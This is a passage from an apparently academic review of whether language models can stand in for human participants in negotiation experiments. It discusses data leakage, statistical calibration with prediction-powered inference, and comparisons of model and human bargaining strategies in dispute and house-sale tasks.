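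Using new scenarios is a good answer to this objection. A researcher can write an exercise after the release of a model whose weights are public and fixed, or use an exercise that has never left the classroom. Random sampling from a complete set of games, as in Manning and Horton's test, also works. The sample will contain about the same proportion of games the model has seen as the whole set does, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the set even if the model has memorised some of it. A complete absence of overlap with the training data is therefore sufficient but not strictly necessary, although Hullman and colleagues describe it as both sufficient and necessary.

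The precautions are harder to take with the models that researchers most want to use. Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data and may keep adjusting a model after its release. Ludwig and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without announcement. They also warn against sending test materials to such services, because the company may use them for further training. An unpublished exercise could then end up in the next model's training data.

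A new scenario prevents leakage, but models may still bargain differently from people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, devised a trading game that was unlikely to be in the models' training data and had 216 people play it in groups of three. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o players started from the same positions and achieved about the same total gains as the human groups, but they did so by making cautious offers that gave a lot away and were usually accepted.

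### Does helpfulness training make models give way?

One explanation for such offers is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect people's judgements of alternative answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer obliging answers, the model learns to oblige. This habit may persist when a researcher tells the model to play a seller, so that it treats the buyer's demands somewhat like a user's requests and gives way where a person would hold out. When both bargainers are models with this habit, each makes generous offers and readily accepts the other's.

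If this is right, it would produce the damaging kind of error. A model that gives way to everybody might concede 14 points to an angry counterpart, as people do, but 13 to a calm one, where people concede 10. The effect of anger would then shrink from 4 points to 1. A researcher might conclude that anger hardly matters in negotiation, when the model actually had little left to concede.

The mechanism is plausible but still a conjecture. Qian and colleagues compared people with finished assistants, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their experiment can't separate the effect of helpfulness training from other influences on a model's offers. Binz and colleagues compared models before and after assistant training and found that the training made them worse at predicting people's choices, but they measured this across many psychology experiments and did not isolate concessions in bargaining.

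Other results don't fit well with the idea that helpfulness training makes models concede. In one of the sales games, GPT-4 as a buyer kept 19 of the 20 units of surplus. In the MIT competition, agents running on GPT-4o-mini repeatedly walked away from a ruthless counterpart instead of giving in. The model pairs that Jiang and Akçakır studied succeeded much less often than people until the researchers told them to cooperate. These results don't rule out an effect of helpfulness training, since the prompts differed between experiments and some included instructions to be tough. But they do mean that the role, the rules or the prompt can override any general tendency to concede.

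A direct test would run two versions of an open model, one from before assistant training and one from after, in the same matched simulation. If only the later version conceded more than people do, that would support the explanation. Raw text predictors follow instructions poorly, so the researcher would also have to make sure that the earlier version was actually negotiating.

Better prompts don't remove the need for human data, though defenders can argue that the cause of an error hardly matters if a prompt corrects it. A prompt that brings the models' average concession into line with people's can still leave their response to anger or a deadline wrong. And without human data on a new scenario, nobody knows how tough the prompt should make the models.

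### The worry about what researchers will study

The objections so far concern whether a particular simulation gives the right answer. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), the psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri argue more broadly that replacing human participants with models will narrow what scientists study while leading them to overestimate how widely their findings apply.

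Crockett and Messeri argue that when researchers moved experiments from the laboratory to online platforms, they gained speed and more participants but came to favour tasks that a person can do alone at a computer. Scientists now judge models by how well they match data from those tasks. A good match therefore shows that a model resembles what Crockett and Messeri call "the tamed laboratory subject", already a simplified version of a person. In negotiation, this subject types messages to a stranger about a fixed list of issues. The exchange leaves out tone of voice, silences, gestures and the prospect of dealing with the same person next year, so a simulation that reproduces it perfectly leaves them out too.

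The same worry applies to who is bargaining. Simulation could help researchers study people they can't easily recruit, but those people are often the least represented in models' training data. *Which Humans?* (2023) found that models' performance on psychological tasks most resembled that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance weakened as populations became less like these, with a correlation of −0.70. Those models are now old, so the figure may no longer hold, but researchers who simulate bargainers from other societies need evidence that newer models don't show the same pattern.

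Money makes the narrowing more likely. Nautilus cites an exploratory project that cost $2,125 with simulated participants and would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett warns that social scientists who seek money from technology companies have reason to choose questions that suit those companies and that automated tools can handle. This could lead to a scientific monoculture. Crockett recommends open models with documented training data, which would also make it easier to check for leakage, and continued support for fieldwork and other methods that are hard to automate.

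A direct reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls the critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them to help researchers study a wider range of people, with human data to validate the results. Vaccaro and Curhan take a similar position on negotiation and acknowledge that the evidence on whether pairs of models behave like pairs of people is mixed. Both make a sensible case for using models in research, but not for replacing human participants with them.

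Crockett and Messeri's prediction about the field is harder to assess than the statistical objections because it depends on what scientists choose to do. Personality engineering is a partial counterexample, since it covers the very warm and very dominant negotiators whom researchers have neglected in human experiments. But if researchers use only agents to settle how such people would fare, they will have less reason to look for them.

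## The case for combining simulated and human negotiations

Simulated negotiations can be inaccurate and still help researchers estimate how people negotiate. Suppose a model's prices are 5 points too low on average but tend to be higher for the pairs of people who settled on higher prices. A researcher with enough human data to measure both the bias and the correlation can use the simulations to improve an estimate of what people do. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) build a method on this idea in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. They treat a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations" and human participants as the gold standard. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, similarly use predictions as extra measurements within an experiment on people, not as substitutes for the participants.

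Researchers can use human data to test ideas that came from the simulations, or they can analyse both kinds of data together and use the human data to correct the estimate.

### Screening ideas before a human study

The first approach, "simulate-then-validate", reverses the order of the argument for substitution. A researcher who wants to know which opening message leads to the most deals might write 40 versions, run each one in 500 simulated pairs, and test the three most successful with human pairs. Only the human study counts as evidence about people. If the simulation was wrong about a message, the researcher wastes some of the human study's budget but does not publish a false result.

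Hullman and colleagues say that simulated runs can reveal confusing instructions or a badly worded attention check before any participant sees them. They say researchers can also simulate published experiments and spend their replication budget on the findings that look fragile. Small human pilots are a poor alternative because they have so little statistical power that a significant effect is often a fluke.

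A little evidence comes from bargaining. Hullman and colleagues describe a project by Manning and coworkers that simulated four social situations, including two people bargaining over a mug and an auction with rising prices. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, which is a good score, but the two failures were among the smaller effects. Screening would be most valuable for small effects, since a modest human pilot could have found the large ones by itself.

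Because simulations produce too many significant results, some researchers suggest using them only to rank candidate messages. Hullman and colleagues reply that the ranking will be less precise than it looks, and that only comparison with human results can show how much less. A simple precaution is to include a few low-ranked messages in the human study. If these do as well as the top-ranked messages, the screening was no better than picking at random.

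Simulated effects are also a bad guide to how many people to recruit, since models tend to exaggerate effect sizes. The number of pairs needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who expects a difference of 4 points when the true one is 2 will recruit a quarter of the pairs the study needs.

### Correcting an average price

The best-known method of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 for any study with a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions. For an average, such as the average price in a sale, the estimate is

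estimate = Ȳ + λ (F̄ₙ₊ − F̄ₙ).

Ȳ is the average price in the n human dyads. F̄ₙ is the average price in simulations of those same dyads, and F̄ₙ₊ is the average in N further simulated dyads with no human counterpart. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the simulations can change the estimate. When λ is zero, the estimate is the human average.

Suppose 100 pairs of people agree on an average price of 52. Their matched simulations average 47, and 2,000 further simulations average 48. If the difference between the two simulated averages gets a weight of 1, the estimate is 52 + (48 − 47) = 53. With a weight of 0.5, it is 52 + 0.5 × (48 − 47) = 52.5.

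The adjustment raises the estimate even though the simulated prices are lower than the human ones, because it depends on the difference between the two simulated averages. The simulated prices were lower for the 100 pairs in the study than for pairs in general. This suggests that the study happened to recruit pairs who settle low, perhaps because it included several unusually stubborn buyers, so the estimate goes up to compensate. The model's overall error of 5 points is present in both simulated averages and cancels out. If every simulated price were 20 points lower, the averages would be 27 and 28 and the estimate would be the same.

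With a weight of 1, the calculation can also start from the large simulation and add the average error found in the human sample: 48 + (52 − 47) = 53. Egami and colleagues proposed a correction of this form for imperfect labels.

A related method, from Ludwig and colleagues, uses the human sample to learn how the model's error varies with the circumstances, then subtracts the expected error from each simulated result. In the example where a model halved the effect of anger, a researcher with human dyads in both conditions could correct the simulated averages from 11 and 13 to 10 and 14. Hullman and colleagues point out that this only works if the researcher learns the pattern of errors accurately. If the pattern reflects chance features of the human sample, the correction will be wrong.

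### How many human dyads the simulations are worth

Calibration is worth the trouble only if it makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate, from which its precision follows. Write σ² for the variance of the human prices, τ² for the variance of the simulated prices, and r for the correlation between each human dyad's price and the price in its matched simulation. Then

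variance = σ²/n + λ²τ² (1/n + 1/N) − 2λrστ/n.

The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second is the noise that the simulations add, and the third is the noise they remove by tracking the human results. The weight that makes the total smallest is

best λ = (rσ/τ) / (1 + n/N),

and putting this weight into the formula leaves

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² N/(n + N)).

A study of m human dyads and no simulations has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many human dyads would give the same precision, which is called the effective sample size:

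effective sample size = n / (1 − r² N/(n + N)).

With 100 human dyads (n), 2,000 further simulations (N) and a correlation (r) of 0.35, the effective sample size is about 113. Here r² is 0.1225 and N/(n + N) is 0.952. Their product is 0.117, and 100/(1 − 0.117) is about 113. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation r | 100 human dyads are worth | Confidence interval narrows by |
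|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 | 2% |
| 0.35 | 113 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 131 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 188 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 438 | 52% |

Running more simulations barely helps. Even an unlimited number would only raise 113 to 114, because the limit comes from the correlation.

The choice of weight matters more. If human and simulated prices vary equally and the correlation is 0.35, the best weight is a third, and the estimate in the example becomes 52.3. With a weight of 1, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 74 human dyads, so the researcher would do better to use the 100 human dyads without the simulations. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a weight of 1 reduces the variance in both groups of an experiment only if human outcomes rise by at least half a point for each point that the predictions rise.

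In these formulas, the correlation r measures how well a simulation predicts which pairs within one study settle on high prices. It differs from the figure of about 0.85 in the comparison of 70 survey experiments, which measures how well models predicted which experiments had large effects. Predicting differences between pairs within a study is usually much harder.

The same applies to estimating the effect of an experimental condition. Researchers can calibrate the average in each group and subtract one from the other, but how much the simulations help depends on the correlation within each group. A model could predict exactly how much anger changes the average concession and still not improve the estimate if it couldn't predict which angry pairs would concede more than others.

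### Measured gains

The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a model. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of just under 13 per cent. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The study used 100 human answers per question and four now-dated models, GPT-4o mini and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With a weight chosen from the human data, the average error fell to between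 3 and 5 per cent. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14 per cent, from models given a description of each person's past eating habits. The same kind of prompt gained only 1 per cent on the Supreme Court question.

Krsteski and colleagues also found that trusting the model fully, with a weight of 1, reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43 per cent on average. The best weights averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the method's light use of the simulations was justified.

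Other studies report similar gains. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* reports that combining predictions from several models can reduce the number of participants needed by up to 20 per cent. Arbour and colleagues examined a large set of survey experiments, an email marketing trial and an experiment on a technology platform, and call the gains "real if modest".

Newer models may predict people better, but chance in human behaviour limits how accurate they can be. The same two people could negotiate the same sale twice and agree on different prices because one remark took the conversation in another direction. If such chance events account for half the variation in prices, no simulation based on the pair's characteristics can have a correlation above 0.71 with the actual prices, and adding simulations to 100 human dyads can never make them more informative than 200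 human dyads alone.

A cheaper alternative to simulation is to adjust estimates for participants' ordinary characteristics, such as age or earlier test scores, as experimenters have long done. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which this reduced variance by a median of roughly 25 per cent, about twice the reduction that a correlation of 0.35 achieves. They also find that conventional statistical models can match or beat language models when the information is already numerical. Much of what distinguishes one negotiating pair from another is numerical, including the two reservation prices and any personality scores, so a simple regression might predict prices as well as a simulated conversation does. Simulations are more likely to add something when the information is text, such as the notes each person wrote while preparing.

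### What it means to match a dyad

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions on which the calculations depend. The cases with and without human results must come from the same population. The model must not have been trained on the human data in the study. And the researcher must have the information the model needs for every case, including those with no human result. Each assumption is harder to satisfy in a negotiation study than in a survey.

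A matched simulation has to reflect how each human pair differs from the others. If all 100 human pairs receive the same instructions, and the researcher gives the models only those instructions, the simulations differ from one another only by chance. Simulation 12 is then no more related to human pair 12 than to any other pair, so the correlation between simulated and human results is zero and calibration gains nothing, however realistic the dialogues are. To be useful, the simulation needs facts about both the buyer and the seller that vary between pairs and affect the price, such as each person's private values, priorities, experience or personality, assigned to the correct role.

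The 2,000 further dyads need such profiles too. Survey researchers can often get theirs from a census, but no census measures how stubborn people are. A researcher could give a personality questionnaire to 4,000 people who never negotiate, but that might cost far more than recruiting another 13 pairs. Inventing the profiles would cost less, but the invented sellers might be tougher than the real ones. If so, the further simulations might average 51 instead of 48. With a weight of 1, the estimate would then be 52 + (51 − 47) = 56, and a larger human sample would not remove the error.

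Simulating new pairs of the same participants does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. A hundred sellers and a hundred buyers can form 10,000 pairs. If the experiment observed only 100 of them, a researcher could simulate the other 9,900, but those pairs would contain the same 200 people. If the study happened to recruit stubborn buyers, they would be in both sets of pairs, so comparing the simulated average for the 100 observed pairs with that for the other 9,900 would not reveal the problem.

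Experiments that compare two conditions can avoid this problem. Arbour and colleagues recommend simulating only the dyads that took part and including each dyad's predicted outcome as a covariate in an ordinary regression. If the dyads assigned to an angry counterpart were already likely to settle high, the regression adjusts for that. This method needs no additional dyads or profiles, and a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and actual outcomes within each condition still reduces the variance of the estimated effect by about 12 per cent.

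Impasse causes a problem that surveys don't have, because a pair that fails to agree has no price. A human pair may walk away while its simulation ends in a deal, or the reverse, and dropping all such cases leaves a group that is no longer a random sample of pairs. Calibrating an outcome that exists for every pair is safer, such as each side's gain, with an impasse counted as zero when neither side has another offer. For the deal rate, researchers can follow Arbour and colleagues' advice on yes-or-no outcomes by simulating each pair many times and using the share of runs that end in a deal instead of a single simulated result.

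The rule about training data is less strict than the one for uncorrected substitution. A model may have seen the published exercise, and even the usual settlement, as long as it hasn't learned from the human pairs in the study. But researchers can break this rule without retraining the model. If they try 30 prompts and keep the one that best matches their 100 human pairs, they have fitted the simulation to those pairs, and its errors will look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and show with data on house prices that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the prompt with a separate set of human pairs. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training a model and correcting it, the error was smallest when they used 20 per cent for training and 80 per cent for correction.

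Even when all the assumptions hold, calibration corrects only the number the researcher set out to estimate. It does not change the simulated dialogues, so a corrected average price does not justify quoting the transcripts as examples of how people argue. Correcting an overall average can also make the estimates for some groups worse. After Krsteski and colleagues corrected the average in the diet survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women.

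### Too few dyads to choose the weight

The formula for the effective sample size assumes that the researcher knows the best weight. In practice, the weight has to come from the same human dyads, and a small sample may suggest a bad one. Van Loon and Kanopka write in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a guide to their software, that any positive correlation helps. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that this is false for small samples. If the data follow a normal distribution and the number of simulations is unlimited, calibration beats the human average only when

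r > 1/√(n − 2).

With 100 human dyads the correlation must exceed 0.10, which is easy enough. With 20 it must exceed 0.24.

Mani and colleagues found that using the same dyads to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The usual solution, which van Loon and Kanopka also recommend, is to split the human sample, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. But each weight then comes from half as many dyads, which raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.14 for 100 dyads and 0.35 for 20. At the correlation studies have found so far, a researcher with 20 human dyads would gain nothing.

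### Would the human dyads be enough?

Hullman and colleagues favour calibration over substitution, but they ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as happy using the human data alone.

At present, it often makes more sense to recruit a few more people than to add simulations. If simulated and human outcomes have a correlation of 0.35 and simulations are plentiful, 88 human pairs give the same precision as 100 pairs without simulations. At 5 dollars per participant, saving 12 pairs saves 120 dollars, but the researcher has to build a simulation, obtain profiles and defend extra assumptions. Keeping all 100 pairs and adding simulations would make the confidence interval 6 per cent narrower, which will seldom change a conclusion. Krsteski and colleagues found that the gain shrank as they raised the number of human answers from 50 to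 200. The method therefore helps least when the human sample is already large, and it becomes unreliable when the sample is tiny.

The objection is weaker when people are expensive. If the negotiators are executives who cost 500 dollars each, the same 12 pairs are worth 12,000 dollars. The objection would also be much weaker if models predicted individual pairs better. Van Loon and Kanopka give an example with a budget of 5,000 dollars, where each person costs 5 dollars and each prediction costs a cent. Spending it all on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060, while using 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases reduces it to 0.043. But the data are artificial, and the code that generates them builds in correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and outcomes, roughly twice what the studies of real people imply.

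So a pilot should come first. A researcher can simulate perhaps 100 existing human dyads, measure the correlation between simulated and human outcomes, and stop if it is low. This takes little work where the human data already exist, and the correlation also shows how well the model predicts differences between pairs.

Vaccaro and Curhan propose calibration for their large experiments on warmth and dominance. This is reasonable for personas that people can adopt. But there would be almost no human pairs from which to calculate a correction for the rare combinations of traits that make personality engineering attractive, and errors measured on ordinary negotiators may not apply to those combinations.

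Nobody seems to have published a calibrated estimate from simulated negotiation dialogues. Vaccaro and Curhan described it as a proposal in September 2026, and the gains reported above come from moral dilemmas, surveys, marketing and online platforms. No one knows whether simulated pairs would reach a correlation of 0.35 with human pairs. The correlation might be lower, because a negotiated price depends on two people and a long exchange of messages, or higher, because reservation prices limit what any pair can agree on.

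Language models may be ready to rate human negotiations sooner than they are ready to simulate them. People would still do all the negotiating, and the model would replace only some of the questionnaires. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when models label existing text than when they predict behaviour, because labelling involves less randomness. In the MIT study, for example, AI ratings of human transcripts had a correlation of 0.576 with the participants' own ratings. If researchers had a very large archive of similar transcripts without questionnaires, calibration could make the study's 228 human ratings as informative as about 340.

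## Do the models use the same strategies as people?

To measure how closely models negotiate like people, researchers need both to negotiate the same case. The most detailed comparisons so far use an argument about a basketball jersey from *KODIS*, a collection of human dialogues (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

### The jersey dispute

The buyer ordered the jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller replies that it was the item advertised and that there are no refunds. Each has read a different account of events and learns that the other has posted a hostile review. They have to settle whether the buyer gets a refund, who takes down a review and who apologises.

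Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries in 2023 and 2024. Most argued with another person, and the rest argued with GPT-4 because no partner was free. Each participant first divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. Participants earned 3.50 dollars, plus a bonus of up to 3 dollars that depended on how many of their points they won. The partners took turns typing messages, and after eight messages either could make a final offer or walk away. The bonus for an impasse was only 70 cents, yet about 18 per cent of the dialogues between people ended in one, compared with 3.5 per cent in a similar corpus of ordinary deal-making.

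Anger probably explains much of the difference. In deal-making, people often take an angry remark as a sign that they have pushed too far, and they make concessions. In a dispute, anger tends to provoke more anger. Buyers in the jersey dispute usually started angrier than sellers. In the dialogues that ended in an impasse, sellers responded angrily and buyers grew angrier. In those that ended in a deal, sellers held back and buyers calmed down. To stand in for people in disputes, a model would have to reproduce both patterns in roughly the right proportions.

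Researchers often classify what people say in disputes using a scheme that Ury, Brett and Goldberg introduced in 1988. An appeal to interests refers to what someone needs or cares about, such as the nephew's illness. An appeal to rights invokes a rule or a standard of fairness, such as the shop's refund policy. An appeal to power is a threat or an accusation. The version used for the jersey dispute adds proposals, concessions and expressions of optimism. These count as cooperative, as do appeals to interests, while appeals to rights and power count as competitive. Statements of fact and remarks about procedure are neutral, and a residual category covers everything else, mostly thanks, apologies and short replies.

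### Four models and 248 human pairs

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used the 248 human dialogues with complete personality data for both people. They simulated 250 dialogues with each of four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each dialogue, two copies of the same model played the buyer and the seller. Each copy received its side of the story, a set of priorities and a personality described by 15 adjectives, with "very" or "a bit" to show how strong a trait was.

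The simulated personalities followed the same overall distribution as the participants', but no simulated pair copied a particular human pair. The study can therefore show whether the models produce the same range of dialogues as people, but not whether they predict which people will quarrel, as calibration requires.

To compare strategies, Kwon and colleagues worked out what share of each dialogue fell into each category and measured how far apart two dialogues were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are a category's shares in the two dialogues and m is the average of p and q, then

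divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where Σ means adding up over the categories. Two dialogues with the same mix score 0, and two with no category in common score 1. A dialogue split evenly between facts and proposals scores 0.31 against one that consists only of proposals.

People also differ from one another, so a model shouldn't have to match every human dialogue exactly. Kwon and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the average divergence between two human dialogues, which was 0.127:

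strategy gap = | average divergence between simulated and human dialogues − 0.127 |.

They used similar gaps for anger. A small classifier rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1, giving each dialogue a sequence of ratings. One gap compares how anger rises and falls, after stretching or compressing one sequence to line it up with the other, so two arguments with the same pattern count as similar even if one takes longer. The other gap compares the average amount of anger.

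| | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy gap | – | 0.018 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Gap in the course of anger | – | 0.363 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 |
| Gap in the amount of anger | – | 0.367 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 |
| Dialogues ending in a walk-away | 13% | 0% | 22% | 18% | 53% |
| Average number of rounds | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 |

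Claude was by far the closest to people in strategy but the furthest from them in the amount of anger. GPT-4.1 was closest on both measures of anger and on how much the two speakers adopted each other's wording. Gemini was closest in its use of words associated with interests, rights and power, though not in the strategies themselves. No model was closest to people overall, and every gap in the table was statistically significant, even Claude's gap of 0.018.

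The walk-away rates don't follow the strategy gaps either. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest strategy gap, but its walk-away rate was the closest to the human rate of 13 per cent. Claude had the smallest gap, but its pairs almost never walked away. Researchers who chose Claude for its human-like strategies would therefore have almost no data on why disputes break down.

A small strategy gap also doesn't prove that a model negotiates like people. Suppose half of all human pairs only argued about facts and the other half only exchanged proposals. Two human dialogues picked at random would then differ by 0.5 on average. A model that only argued about facts would also differ from the human dialogues by 0.5 on average, so its gap would be zero even though it never exchanged proposals. Researchers therefore also have to check how much the simulated dialogues vary. Claude's result probably didn't arise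 this way, because its overall shares of facts and of appeals to power were also close to the human ones.

The simulated pairs varied much less in anger than the human pairs, some of which stayed calm while others were furious. Among the models, GPT-4.1 and Claude varied the most, but GPT-4.1 still varied less than people did.

The simulated pairs were also rated angrier, averaging about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.65 for Claude, compared with 0.29 for people. This is surprising for assistants trained to be polite, and the classifier may explain part of it. In one Claude dialogue that Kwon and colleagues print, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and adds, "I don't need a refund if you could please apologize". The classifier rated that message 0.87 for anger. If it rates long, emotional but conciliatory messages as angry, it will exaggerate the anger of any model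 that writes them.

### What each side says, and when

The same group returned to the jersey dispute in 2026 with *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues mainly tested the effects of personality, which often differed between models and people, but they also give the fullest description of what each side said. They simulated 250 dialogues each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 500 with GPT-4o mini. The table shows what percentage of statements by bargainers who scored high on extraversion were of each kind. The figures for the other personality traits were all within five percentage points of these.

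| Kind of statement | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 22 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Proposals | 23 | 33 | 29 | 47 |
| Concessions | 9 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Interests | 12 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Rights | 7 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Power | 6 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Other | 21 | 7 | 23 | 20 |

The biggest difference between the models and people is in how much they argue about facts. Hale and colleagues gave the two sides conflicting accounts so that they would argue about what had happened, and people did. In one human dialogue, the seller offers to send a link to the original listing, and the buyer replies that the seller must have changed it after the sale. GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly skipped this argument and discussed terms. Claude did argue about the facts, but proposals and concessions made up almost half of what it said, compared with less than a third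 for people.

The models also used the strategies in a different order from people. People began mainly with facts, turned to interests, proposals and concessions later, and ended with more thanks and apologies, which fall into the residual category. GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied on proposals from the start. Claude came closest to the human order, using fewer facts and more interests and concessions as the dialogue went on. In general, though, the models made concessions earlier than people and kept making them, and their mix of statements changed less over the dialogue.

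Part of this is due to the instructions. According to the supplement to *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, the prompt required each model to include a compromise or concession whenever it rejected an offer and to negotiate over at least three issues, and it included sample dialogues. The models could also submit a formal offer at any turn, whereas people had to exchange eight messages first. These rules would produce early proposals and concessions even in a model that otherwise argued like a person. They can't be the whole explanation, because all three models had the same rules and still ranged from 2 to 20 per cent in their use of facts. Rerunning the simulations without those lines of the prompt would be inexpensive and would show how much they matter.

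Kwon and colleagues also looked at how bargainers responded to each other. People answered a competitive statement with another competitive one 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 26 for Gemini and 13 for Claude. When the message was not competitive, people still responded competitively 23 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 17 for Gemini and 11 for Claude. People returned cooperative moves 69 per cent of the time. All three models did so more often, with Claude and GPT-4o mini at about 90 per cent.

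These figures qualify Claude's good result on strategy. Two models can use facts, proposals and threats in the same proportions as people and still respond to each other quite differently, because the proportions don't show who said what in reply to whom. People answer a hostile remark with another about a third of the time, and such exchanges can build into the spiral that Hale and colleagues found before an impasse. With Claude, the spiral seldom starts. Gemini also escalated less often than people, but its pairs walked away from more than half of the disputes in the 2025 study, so its impasses probably had a different cause from human ones.

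### Can a model code the dialogues?

All these percentages depend on how a language model classified the statements. The first study used GPT-4.1 and the second used GPT-4o. Kwon and colleagues first asked three people to classify 25 of the human dialogues, but these people disagreed too often. The same three then judged whether the model's labels were right, and they agreed well on this. The models were 81 per cent accurate when measured against the corrected labels.

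Someone checking a label may accept a plausible one even if they would have chosen a different one themselves. The check also covered only human dialogues. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) reports that a model matched human coders on only 30 per cent of real statements when it learned the coding scheme from tidy invented sentences, but on 70 per cent when its examples came from real transcripts. So a coder that does well on people's short, untidy messages may do worse on the long, polished messages that models write.

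Still, coding that is 81 per cent accurate is good enough to support the largest differences. Facts made up 22 per cent of people's statements and 2 per cent of Gemini's, and miscoding could explain that gap only if the coder missed nearly every factual statement Gemini made. But coding errors could easily produce the small differences for Claude, such as the one between 4 and 6 per cent for appeals to power.

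The human data have limits too. Hale and colleagues note that their participants were anonymous, had no real relationship with each other and were acting out a single invented case for pay. Someone who had really bought the wrong present for a dying child might behave differently. Any match between people and models is therefore less impressive, since both were playing a part. The mismatches are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because paid role-play is the kind of experiment that simulated dyads would replace.

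### Concessions in a house sale

Concessions in a dispute are hard to measure because some, such as an apology, have no obvious monetary value. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case, the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human data came from *Language of Bargaining* (2023), in which pairs of participants negotiated once by talking and once by typing only numbers. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, in words and again in numbers only.

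They summarised each side's offers with an S-shaped curve:

offer at turn x = d + b tanh(ax − c).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so the offers run from about d − b to about d + b. The parameter a sets how sudden the change is, and c sets when it comes. For example, a buyer with d = 230 and b = 3 (in thousands of dollars), a = 1 and c = 3 makes offers of about 227.1, 227.7, 230.0, 232.3 and 232.9 over five turns. This buyer holds out, gives way in the middle and then holds out again. A seller's curve slopes downwards, so a is negative.

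Two measures follow from the curve. Burstiness is the steepest rate of concession, which is |a| times |b| after rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1. Rigidity is the share of the negotiation that falls outside the period of rapid movement:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of turns. The buyer in the example has a rigidity of 1 − 1.32/5, or 0.74. With a = 0.3, the same buyer would concede at a fairly steady rate and have a rigidity of 0.12.

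When they bargained in words, human buyers had a median rigidity of 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. The simulated sellers had similar rigidity, at 0.56 to 0.74, and similar burstiness. The simulated buyers were less rigid than human buyers, ranging from 0.39 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.008 for GPT-4.1 mini, and their burstiness was also lower. Human buyers tended to hold their position and then move quickly, while the simulated buyers shifted gradually.

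These figures are less reliable than they look, because a curve with four adjustable values can fit almost any sequence of offers when the average negotiation lasts only five or six turns. The settlement prices are more reliable. Human pairs settled at a median of 230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini both had a median of 225,000, the price at which the buyer gets the whole surplus. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 226,300 and 228,500.

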